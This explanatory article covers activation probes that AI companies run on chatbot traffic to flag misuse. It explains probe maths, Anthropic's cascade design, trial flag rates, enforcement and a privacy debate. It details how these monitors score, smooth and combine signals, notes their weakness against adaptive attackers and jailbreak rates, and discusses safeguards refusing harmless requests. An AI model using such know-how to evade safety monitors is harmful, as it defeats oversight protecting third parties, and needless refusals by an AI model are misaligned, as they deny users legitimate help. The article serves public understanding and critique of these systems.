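# Activation monitors that flag AI users: surveillance, false positives and due process

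## How AI companies use a model's internal signals to flag misuse

Activation monitoring is a way to detect misuse of an AI chatbot using the numbers its language model computes as it runs, in addition to the text of the conversation. A small classifier, called a probe, uses those numbers to score how closely a conversation resembles forbidden ones, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. If the score is high enough, the company's software can stop the answer or send the conversation for a closer check.

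Three large developers have said publicly that they use probes this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a detailed design in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was also using probes against hacking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the research behind the misuse probes in Google's Gemini. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added what it calls activation classifiers in July 2026.

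Probes take little enough compute to run on everything that users type. Some people regard such monitoring as a necessary safeguard against catastrophic misuse, while others call it surveillance. A third group would accept it only if flagged users had a right to notice, reasons and a review. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the probe measures and what a company does when the score is high.

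### From activations to a flag

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict what comes next, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The software normally discards the activations after this calculation. But they vary consistently with the subject of the text, so a classifier can learn which patterns go with, for example, instructions for making a toxin.

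The simplest classifier for the job is a linear probe. Write *x* for the list of activations at one token, *w* for an equally long list of weights, and *b* for a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, adds *b*, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Engineers call the sum inside the brackets the logit. A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05.

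The weights come from labelled examples. For their 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about bioweapons and half harmless. Claude models wrote all the prompts, following a list of permitted and restricted content. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until p is near 1 for the harmful prompts and near 0 for the rest.

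A score of p = 0.95 on a live conversation does not mean there is a 95% chance that the user is misusing the model. The training labels describe texts, not people, and half of the training set is harmful, whereas harmful requests are rare in real traffic.

A score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold, which the company chooses. A common method is to run the classifier on ordinary conversations and adjust the threshold until it flags a tolerable share of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper that sets out Anthropic's design, sets that share at 0.1% for its main comparisons, using WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway a "safety margin", and says it made this margin wider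 for its Claude Fable 5 model than for others.

### Why a probe costs almost nothing

A probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized open model, which they take to have 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all the layers has about 188,000 weights and needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Processing the same token with a separate small model of 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

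The lower cost of probes changes who gets monitored. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that using one Claude model to filter a larger one's traffic adds about 25% to the cost of running the larger model. That expense gives a company a reason to screen selectively. A probe removes that reason, so screening every conversation becomes the default.

### Constitutional Classifiers++, step by step

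Anthropic's design is the one outsiders can follow most closely. It targets requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the version described here guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The design is a cascade in which a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more.

The probe runs first and scores every exchange, meaning the user's prompt together with the model's reply. It produces a new score with each token the model generates, so it can act in the middle of an answer.

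The software then smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, because a single token can produce an unusually high score for no good reason. It keeps a running average in which each new score counts for a fixed fraction and the previous average for the rest. With a fraction of one half, the value used in the 2025 study, a lone score of 1 among zeros lifts the average to 0.5, and it falls to 0.25 at the next token. Three scores of 1 in a row lift it to 0.875, so only the run of three would cross a threshold of 0.8.

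Each training label covers a whole exchange, but two replies can open with the same innocent paragraph and only one of them go on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score is highest. The probe can then score the opening of a dangerous reply as harmless without penalty, but it is penalised heavily for a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. More attacks got through when the researchers left out both this weighting and the smoothing than when they used either one alone.

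When the smoothed score passes the first threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained to judge the text of both sides of the conversation. Escalation alone does not cause a refusal, so the first threshold can be set low even if this produces many false alarms. This matters because the probe, when tested on its own, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

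The last step combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the cut-off for refusal were zero. An exchange with a probe logit of 2 and a text classifier logit of −4 would score 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the answer would go through. With a probe logit of 4 and a classifier logit of −3, the score would be 2.2 − 1.35 = 0.85, and the system would refuse even though the text classifier scored the exchange as harmless. The probe therefore triggers the second check and also carries slightly more than half the weight in the final decision. The case for averaging is that the two make different mistakes. On a set of attempted attacks, the scores of the probe and the text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers did, and combining the probe with the text classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

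The cascade adds little compute because the second stage reads only what the first stage escalates. For example, a probe might add 0.1% to the compute needed to run the model, and a text classifier might add 25% if it read everything. If the probe escalates 5.5% of harmless traffic, the two stages together add 0.1 + 0.055 × 25, or about 1.5%, for that traffic. This is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic's plain-language account, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives for the real system on one of the company's larger models.

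### What the December 2025 trial measured

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in what the paper calls a shadow deployment. In engineering, this means testing a new system on real conversations and logging its verdicts without letting them affect what users get. The share of queries reported as "refused" is therefore probably the share the system would have refused.

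The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. In a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalated and 500 flagged. The combined score cleared about 99% of the escalated exchanges.

Both the paper and the company's summary compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, which makes the improvement look large. The improvement is smaller against the previous-generation setup, which the paper's table lists at 0.073% on production traffic. Two intermediate designs without a probe had lower rates than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The probe mainly made the system cheaper to run and more resistant to attack, without reducing refusals.

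### A flag rate is not a false positive rate

The 0.05% is a flag rate: flagged exchanges divided by all exchanges. A false positive rate divides the harmless exchanges that the system flagged by all the harmless exchanges. To get from one to the other, somebody has to check how many of the 500 flags were right. The range of possibilities is wide:

| Real misuse among the 500 flags | False positives | False positive rate | Precision |
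|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 495 | about 0.05% | 1% |
| 250 | 250 | about 0.025% | 50% |
| 450 | 50 | about 0.005% | 90% |

The false positive rate is tiny in every row because the number of false positives is divided by a million harmless exchanges. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, ranges from almost zero to nearly 100%. Precision is the figure that matters to a person whose conversation has been flagged, but the trial results don't include it.

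Anthropic's two accounts disagree about what the 0.05% measures. The paper defines it as the proportion of queries refused, while Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Taken literally, the summary implies about 500 false positives per million exchanges, which would be nearly every flag the system raised. The summary may well be loosely worded, but the literal reading is not absurd, because the 2025 study's cost estimates assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible part of real traffic, and when misuse is that rare, even a very good monitor raises mostly false flags.

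### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model family in July, introduced activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the three models. When the activations indicate that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The text resumes unless the check finds harm, in which case the answer ends. OpenAI limits this system to higher-risk uses and trains new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

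OpenAI also uses activation classifiers in a more limited role, to help select conversations for closer review. A fast first tier checks whether each conversation is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and some of the classifiers in that tier use activations. If any of them fires, a second model, trained to reason about safety rules, examines the conversation and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company was still using activation classifiers in both ways in September. As described, the activation signal only triggers the second model's review, whereas in Anthropic's design the probe's score also contributes to the final decision.

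### What happens after a flag

The mildest enforcement actions affect a single answer. Public documents firmly tie only refusal to probes, in both Anthropic's design and OpenAI's. Fortune also reported that, alongside the new probes for hacking, Anthropic was expanding its ability to block traffic it identifies as malicious.

The other action at this level is to have a weaker model answer. When a safety classifier fires on a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to the less capable Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). This outcome is milder than a refusal and much more common. The Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early company figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch, so nearly one session in twenty could have. Anthropic describes the classifiers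 behind the switch as smaller, automated AI systems and does not say whether any of them is a probe. OpenAI leaves the switch to users, who can retry a prompt on a weaker model after a block on GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex.

Companies can also act against a user's account, beyond blocking a single answer. OpenAI's published list of measures for biological, chemical and cyber risks includes extra monitoring, a stricter blocking configuration, loss of access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities and, in "higher-concern cases", suspension or a ban. The list has no plain warning. The closest measure is a prompt to apply for a trusted access program, which gives vetted researchers wider permissions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts that the company assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cyber requests, so the model can refuse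 one user a question it would answer for another.

The Astra card describes the closest documented link between a probe and a ban. An account that reaches set risk thresholds in the monitoring systems, which include activation classifiers, may go to deeper automated review and "in certain cases" to manual review. The enforcement decision draws on a variety of signals, including repeated attempts and signs of malicious intent. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is a coarse tool that may catch valuable defensive work.

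Anthropic's documents link bans to tools other than probes. The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that the company uses prompted or specially trained Claude models, which it calls classifiers, for detection and enforcement, and that it acts against violating accounts. The overview doesn't mention probes. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes a mix of automated systems and human review. Google (2026) uses nearly the same words about misuse of its consumer products.

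The most serious action is proactive referral, when a company reports a user to the authorities without being asked. AI companies have made such reports, but OpenAI's list of responses to biological, chemical and cyber risk ends with banning the user. No public document links a referral to an activation probe.

There is no publicly known case in which a probe score alone led to a ban or a report to the police. This is limited reassurance, because the companies do not publish which signal led to which decision. OpenAI promises human review only in some cases, so an account could go from an activation flag through automated review to a ban without anyone at the company looking at the conversation. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has ever happened.

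## The safety case for screening every conversation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give similar reasons for monitoring. Their models can now help with cyberattacks and perhaps with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, and training a model to refuse such requests does not work reliably. The potential victims never agreed to the risk, and often only the company running the model can see the misuse. Defenders of screening can also argue that software that checks every conversation but escalates very few intrudes less than employees reading chats. Other people want the companies to do more, especially since the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter months earlier without telling the police.

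### Capable models and unreliable refusals

The evidence that models are dangerous is firmer for hacking than for biology. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

On biological risk, the companies mostly report uncertainty. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), puts the company's 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for current models, but it does not present the cases it reports as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

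A model trained to refuse harmful requests can still comply when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safety training. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and the newer Astra refused 91.5%. Anthropic reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against one guarded by its first Constitutional Classifiers.

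Monitors can fail under attack too. Google's paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* acknowledges that its techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. The argument for adding a monitor anyway is that two imperfect defences are better than one. If a model's training fails against 10% of attacks and a monitor misses 10%, only 1% get through, provided the two fail independently. They probably don't, because an attacker who can beat one is more likely to beat the other, so the real gain is smaller. A model that refuses harmful requests more reliably also leaves less for a monitor to catch, although each miss matters more as models become more capable.

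### People outside the conversation

A user who dislikes monitoring can choose another service, but an airline passenger has no such choice when a hacker steals passenger records with Claude's help. Anthropic describes one operation in which criminals reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, and another in which hackers it links to the Russian state took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

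These cases show that other people's interests are at stake as well as users', but they do not settle how much monitoring is acceptable. Criminals also plan by letter and telephone, yet few people think someone should check every letter and call. Supporters of screening therefore also argue that the model does part of the criminal's work and that its provider may be the only outsider who can notice the plan.

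Weapons development is the best example for supporters of screening. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually had to reconstruct such programs from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic saw one in progress when a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

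But a provider can see a conversation and still miss the harm. One Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. The instructions to the model looked like ordinary role play, and Anthropic says no single exchange revealed the deception. In another case, a Russian buyer asked for price quotes and tender documents, and each request looked routine. A probe that judges one exchange at a time would have had little evidence of harm in either case.

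### Software in place of human readers

The claim that screening is unintrusive depends on how few conversations are flagged. In Anthropic's December 2025 trial, the cascade flagged about 500 exchanges in a million. On this view, a person whose conversation passes through a probe unflagged loses very little privacy.

Anthropic's summary of the design lists lower cost and fewer refusals as the benefits and does not make this argument. Its threat report describes considerable scrutiny after the automated check. Anthropic examined in detail a bird flu researcher's conversations with Claude, which ran to thousands of messages. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The report does not say how much of this material employees read.

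Anthropic also concludes that classifiers are not enough for advanced biology, because they cannot reliably identify a user's intent. It wants to add information about users' accounts and institutions, stored data and special access for trusted users. If that is right, the safety case supports using software, investigators and identity checks together, rather than simply choosing between software and human readers.

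### What the threat reports document

The companies' main evidence is a series of reports on people they have caught. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described criminals using AI to run a romance scam bot and to profile victims from stolen data. That November, it reported an espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to carry out large parts of the intrusions by itself.

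The largest published set of cases comes from three Anthropic employees. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity caused or could have caused. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

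Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score also draws on Anthropic's own classifiers, so changing them could raise it even if users' behavior stayed the same. In response to the findings, Anthropic expanded its probes to look for the techniques that high-risk accounts used. This is the clearest link between the threat reports and activation monitoring, but it doesn't show what the probes have caught.

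Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more detail about individual cases:

| Case | How it came to light | What Anthropic did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | A biological safety classifier blocked the request, and an investigation followed | Banned the accounts, helped take down the access network, informed governments and other labs | The operator of the access platform returned within days |
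| Bird flu research | Not stated | Banned the user | Not stated |
| Rocket and missile software in Yemen | Internal investigation | Banned the accounts and shared information with partners | The group still had an offline simulation toolkit |
| Dating apps with invented people | Not stated | Banned the accounts and informed other labs, Apple and Google | Not stated |

Only the chikungunya case began with a classifier, and Anthropic does not say whether that classifier included a probe. The classifier blocked every exchange linked to the request. Investigators then found a platform serving dozens of life scientists, which the blocked messages alone would not have revealed. The case supports monitoring as a source of leads, but it also shows that the value of those leads depends heavily on how people follow them up.

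A ban in these reports does not always mean that Anthropic has caught a would-be attacker. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its five biology cases intended harm, and in two of those cases it banned users for working from countries it does not serve. When it disrupts a weapons project, it bans every account it can link to the people involved. One Russian group developing a drone swarm had nine accounts and had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

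OpenAI's recent reports are mainly about political influence. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. One had produced comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers accounts that promoted a self-described expert institute and seem to have reached fairly small audiences. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, adds a Russian and an Iranian operation. These cases show that the company investigates misuse, but they provide little information about activation classifiers, which OpenAI's documents describe for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

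### Monitoring as a condition of release

The companies' safety rules tend to require a level of safety without specifying how to achieve it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model that reaches the High capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them. Monitoring is one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists it among the company's protections.

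The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, also lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a suitable safeguard, alongside others such as training the model to refuse. It does not require activation probes.

A model's release date can now depend on the quality of its developer's monitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers' safeguards determine whether anyone can use an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon (Amodei, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse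 classifiers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers fell short of the standard that more capable models require.

Delaying a release costs a company money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a report about banned accounts. By delaying, the company also admitted that the existing classifiers were not good enough. Amodei's statement does not make clear whether they missed too much misuse or blocked too many harmless requests, or whether the probes caused the problem.

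### Harm prevented and harm displaced

The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel, and do not represent typical misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, for all kinds of policy violation. The 832 accounts in the cyber study span a full year, and the researchers selected them because they had enough detail to analyse. Nobody outside the company can tell from such a selection how often its monitors are right or how much misuse they miss.

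Counting bans would not settle the matter anyway, because a banned user can go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind such operations may use different AI models for different parts of their work. The platform in the chikungunya case used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and the research continued. A Chinese developer of electronic warfare software used Claude alongside a model it ran on its own network, and no AI company can screen the use of a model run that way.

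Driving misuse to another model can still reduce harm if that model is less capable. The bird flu researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company attributes to the classifiers on its stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help, and much less of it than a stronger model would have given. The estimate is the company's own, but the reasoning is sound, because using a less capable model slows a dangerous project down. The benefit shrinks as the alternatives improve, and it is greatest if all the leading companies screen.

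Anthropic also says that only one case of misuse in its September report, which involved copying a model's abilities, involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. Those safeguards may have deterred attackers. But these models are also newer, so people have had less time to misuse them, and any attacks the monitors missed would not appear in the report. To measure prevention directly, a company would have to know what blocked users did next, and it usually can't find out.

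### Rare and very large harms

Supporters of screening reply that, for the worst harms, a short list of confirmed cases proves little. Suppose, for illustration, that an unscreened model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills a million people, which is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If screening stopped half of such attacks, it would save an average of 500 lives a year. Yet even without screening, there would be a 99% chance of no such attack in ten years, so a decade of monitoring would probably produce no confirmed case of a prevented attack. Anthropic reasons in a similar way when it says it restricts biology requests "out of an abundance of caution".

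The reply has merit, but its conclusion depends on a probability nobody has measured. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the same calculation gives one life saved every 20 years. Obstructing legitimate vaccine research could easily do more harm than that. Threat reports don't help distinguish these two situations, since both would produce years without an attack. The company that makes the estimate also builds the model and sells access to it.

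The argument also covers only part of what companies now monitor. It fits pandemic pathogens best. It does not fit romance scams or small influence campaigns, which do limited damage and are common enough for a company to count. A company that wants to screen everyone for these harms should be able to show results. Hacking falls in between. A single attack on essential infrastructure could be disastrous, but most work that looks suspicious is routine, and OpenAI's limits on Astra also block some defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

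## The case that screening every conversation is surveillance

Critics of screening usually start with what people type. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, compares a chat log to a handwritten diary. Its examples include questions about how to get abortion pills and how to escape an abusive relationship. Christakis (2026), a law professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that chatbots encourage people to confide in them while their terms give the companies broad rights that few users read about. Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations, and only Gemini warns users of this in the chat interface.

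Few of these critics want companies to stop monitoring altogether. EFF's post is about government access to chat logs, and Christakis intends his proposals to leave safety monitoring in place. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, accepts that companies need to watch for danger but warns that a duty to report users to the police would encourage "heightened corporate surveillance". The full case against activation monitors therefore has to draw partly on arguments about related practices.

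### Contextual integrity

The most useful theory here is contextual integrity, developed by the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. A patient who describes an illness to a doctor loses no privacy, because people expect to share such information in a clinic. If the doctor then told the patient's employer, that would violate the patient's privacy.

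Five elements describe any such flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transfer, such as consent, confidentiality or a warrant. Changing one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Nissenbaum gives the example of a video camera in a public place. People there can see a passer-by looking at them but not who is watching through the camera, even though, as the camera's defenders point out, any passer-by could see the same people.

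If a new practice departs from existing norms, that counts against it but does not settle whether it is justified. That also depends on how the practice affects people's interests, wider values such as freedom of thought, and the purpose of the setting. Patients who fear exposure, for example, may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. But Nissenbaum accepts that the same test may justify telling public health officials about an infection against the patient's wishes.

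### One conversation, before and after scoring

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that several of his father's chickens have died. He asks whether his father could catch bird flu from them, and what would let the virus spread between people. A probe for biological misuse scores the exchange.

Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, applied contextual integrity to companies' reports to the police. They treat automated detection as a separate stage that comes after the conversation itself. Applied to the man's question, their approach gives roughly this:

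| Element | Asking the question | Scoring it for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The man | The company |
| Recipient | The model, which the company runs | The company's detection system |
| Subject | The man and his father | The man, as a possible rule-breaker |
| Type of information | A question about sick birds and a parent's health | The exchange, plus a score for its resemblance to forbidden ones |
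| Condition of transfer | Use it to write a reply | Use it to look for violations |

Even if no employee reads the exchange, the company now has information that the man never gave it. The terms on which he shared his words have also changed, because he wrote to get help and the software uses what he wrote to decide whether to withhold it.

This analysis depends on Cheon and colleagues' assumption that a conversation serves only to produce a reply and that any other use needs a justification. They describe this as a normative choice, not an observation about users, because norms for talking to AI have yet to settle. Someone who thinks users already expect safety checks would see screening as a smaller change. The researchers accept screening for abuse if the company discloses its scope and standards.

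A defender could also object that the information never leaves the company, since the same company runs both the model and the probe. On that view, only the use has changed, and use is not one of the five elements. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add use as a sixth. She is increasingly persuaded, because a company can obtain data by buying the firm that holds it, even where rules restrict transfers between the two. Adding use would also cover a probe run by the same company as the model.

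### The reply that the model processes the text anyway

The strongest reply to the privacy case is that a probe collects no additional data. The model has to process the man's question to answer it, and it computes the same activations whether or not a probe is attached. If he accepts that processing, he has already provided all the data the probe uses.

Nissenbaum answers a similar argument about companies that draw conclusions from data they lawfully hold. Customers of the American retailer Target might accept that it knew what they bought, but still be shocked that it could tell from their purchases that they were pregnant. In her view, permission to hold purchase records does not automatically cover conclusions drawn from them. By the same reasoning, users who agree to have a question processed have not thereby agreed to a biological risk score.

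The parallel is imperfect because Target uncovered something its customers had not told it, while a misuse probe mostly labels what is already in the text. Anyone reading the bird flu question could see what it was about. The objection is therefore stronger against how the AI company uses the score than against what the score reveals.

Activations also resemble what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, raw signals such as mouse clicks and motion-sensor readings that mean nothing to most people until someone interprets them. People have expectations about who may learn of an illness, but not about who may read a list of 4,096 numbers inside a language model. Nissenbaum admits that her theory is hard to apply to such signals. She argues that whoever interprets them should have to show that the results do no harm, including to "unlucky false positives".

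The reply also leaves open what happens to the score afterwards. The software normally discards activations, but it can store a score. Christakis found that safety scores may persist for seven years, and that a chat a person has reviewed can remain for up to three years after the user deletes it. He is describing safety scores in general, so these periods do not show how long any company keeps a probe's output. Even temporary or "incognito" chats generally allow some short-term storage and access to prevent abuse.

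### Scoring everyone without suspicion

Police normally need grounds for suspicion before they search someone's papers. EFF objects to "keyword" warrants because they reverse that order. The police ask a search company for everyone who typed a certain phrase, then look for a suspect among them. Christakis (2026) describes an equivalent for chatbots, the "reverse-prompt" warrant, in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*

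The constitutional limits on government searches don't automatically apply to companies, but a company that runs a probe on all traffic also checks users before they have given it a reason to. Anthropic's trial system flagged about 500 exchanges per million, or about one in every 2,000 it checked.

Defenders can compare misuse probes to spam filters, which email providers run on every message and hardly anyone calls surveillance. But a spam filter protects the inbox's owner, while a misuse probe protects other people and may act against the user. Airport scanners are a closer comparison because they check everyone for the sake of others, and most travellers put up with them. Travellers can see the scanner, though, and know roughly what it is meant to detect.

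If surveillance requires a person who learns something, then most exchanges on a monitored service are not under surveillance, because software scores them and nobody reads the text. Nissenbaum's article suggests a different test. It treats sorting people into classes for different treatment as a privacy matter in itself, and software can do that alone. This test fits activation monitors better, since they can lead to a refusal without anyone reading the exchange.

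By that test, universal screening is surveillance. It is mild if the company deletes a user's low score at once, and more serious if the company keeps the score with the account.

A severe enough danger can justify surveillance of ordinary behaviour. Nissenbaum discusses ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer that terrorists have used in bombs. In 2011 the US government proposed requiring buyers to register, although nearly all of them presumably wanted it for farming. A probe for pandemic pathogens is arguably justified on the same grounds. But the fertilizer proposal applied only above a set amount, while a probe on all traffic checks every exchange, however trivial.

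### How the purpose can widen

Once a company runs probes on all its traffic, adding another topic takes little work. Engineers need only a new set of labelled training examples and don't have to collect new data from users. Users would see no difference unless the new probe stopped an answer. The company could also train a probe to predict something about the user instead of the request.

The scope of monitoring has already widened somewhat. Within weeks of publishing its design for weapons-related requests, Anthropic was also using probes against hacking, and it later expanded them to cover techniques seen in high-risk accounts. Each addition had a reasonable safety justification, but that does little to reassure critics, who expect a monitor to grow through a series of such additions.

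Governments can add to the pressure. Canada's Bill C-34, which followed the Tumbler Ridge shooting, carries penalties of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. Epoch Times' opinion piece *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, on the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms website, argues that unclear duties and large fines will push companies to monitor more and tell the police more. Geist sees no natural limit to a reporting duty for chatbots, because the same logic would apply equally to emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage.

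In *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, Bélisle-Pipon (2026) criticizes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for offering Canadian officials changes inside the company in place of government oversight. Such an arrangement can subject AI users to policing while leaving the design of the systems to the companies.

This argument is harder to weigh because it is mostly a prediction. Companies have documented using probes to screen for content about weapons, dangerous biology and chemistry, and hacking, but not for political opinions or other lawful speech. They could also already screen for any subject with cheap keyword filters. Probes make it more practical to extend screening to new subjects, because they can recognise a subject without relying on particular words.

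Nissenbaum's account of the American Social Security number suggests that waiting for proof can itself do harm. People warned early on that the number could become a universal identifier, but calls to restrict it succeeded only decades later, after there was evidence of its role in identity fraud. Companies could make the prediction about probes easier to check by publishing a dated list of the topics their probes cover.

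### What people stop asking

EFF says that without privacy protections, people would hold back from using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help, which researchers call a chilling effect. Christakis says that uncertainty about confidentiality already makes users censor themselves, but he doesn't measure this.

The best-known evidence comes from studies comparing what people read and searched for before and after Edward Snowden revealed, in 2013, how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored communications. According to Cheon and colleagues' summary, Penney's 2016 study found that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, and Marthews and Tucker (2014) found a decline in searches for terms that users thought could attract the government's attention. In a survey Penney published in 2017, most respondents expected to search more cautiously if they knew the government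 was watching.

The first two studies are more persuasive because they measured what people did. Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so at least part of the decline in Wikipedia views probably came from people with nothing to hide. But before-and-after comparisons can also reflect other news, and all three studies concern a government, which can prosecute people. A chatbot company can usually do no more than refuse an answer or close an account, though this difference is smaller when companies report users to the police on their own initiative.

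Some evidence comes from outside government surveillance. An article in Tech Policy Press describes a study in which participants learned that someone was monitoring their social media use. Some then posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and chose more "appropriate" language. The article argues, rather than shows, that the same applies to chatbots.

Most research on chatbot users concerns what they understand and accept. Ive and colleagues, cited by Christakis, found that 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. According to Cheon and colleagues, Tran and colleagues (2025) found that users' acceptance of disclosure to third parties depends on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. Neither finding shows that monitoring makes people ask chatbots fewer questions. Cheon and colleagues leave it to future surveys to determine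 whether knowing about police referrals discourages people from seeking help.

The 76% figure also complicates the argument, since a monitor cannot make people hold back if they have never heard of it. The effect may be small now and grow as more users learn about screening. Publishing the rules could then make it worse, although Cheon and colleagues expect the opposite because they see uncertainty as part of what makes people cautious.

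A chilling effect would be hard for a company to notice, because someone who decides not to ask about an abusive partner leaves no record. A prevented attack leaves no record either, so the privacy case and the safety case both rest partly on events that nobody can count.

### The comparison with scanning phones

Opponents of screening sometimes draw on an earlier dispute about client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own phone or computer checks files for forbidden material such as images of child sexual abuse. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Harold Abelson and 13 co-authors warned that such scanning would create serious security and privacy risks. Like client-side scanning, activation monitoring checks everyone, and somebody other than the user decides what to look for and can add to the list.

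Scanning a phone reaches photographs and notes that its owner has never sent to anyone. An ordinary chatbot conversation is already on the company's servers, where the model needs readable text to answer. A probe there opens no new way into the user's device, so most of the security objection does not apply. The objections to checking people without suspicion and to lists of search targets that can grow still apply.

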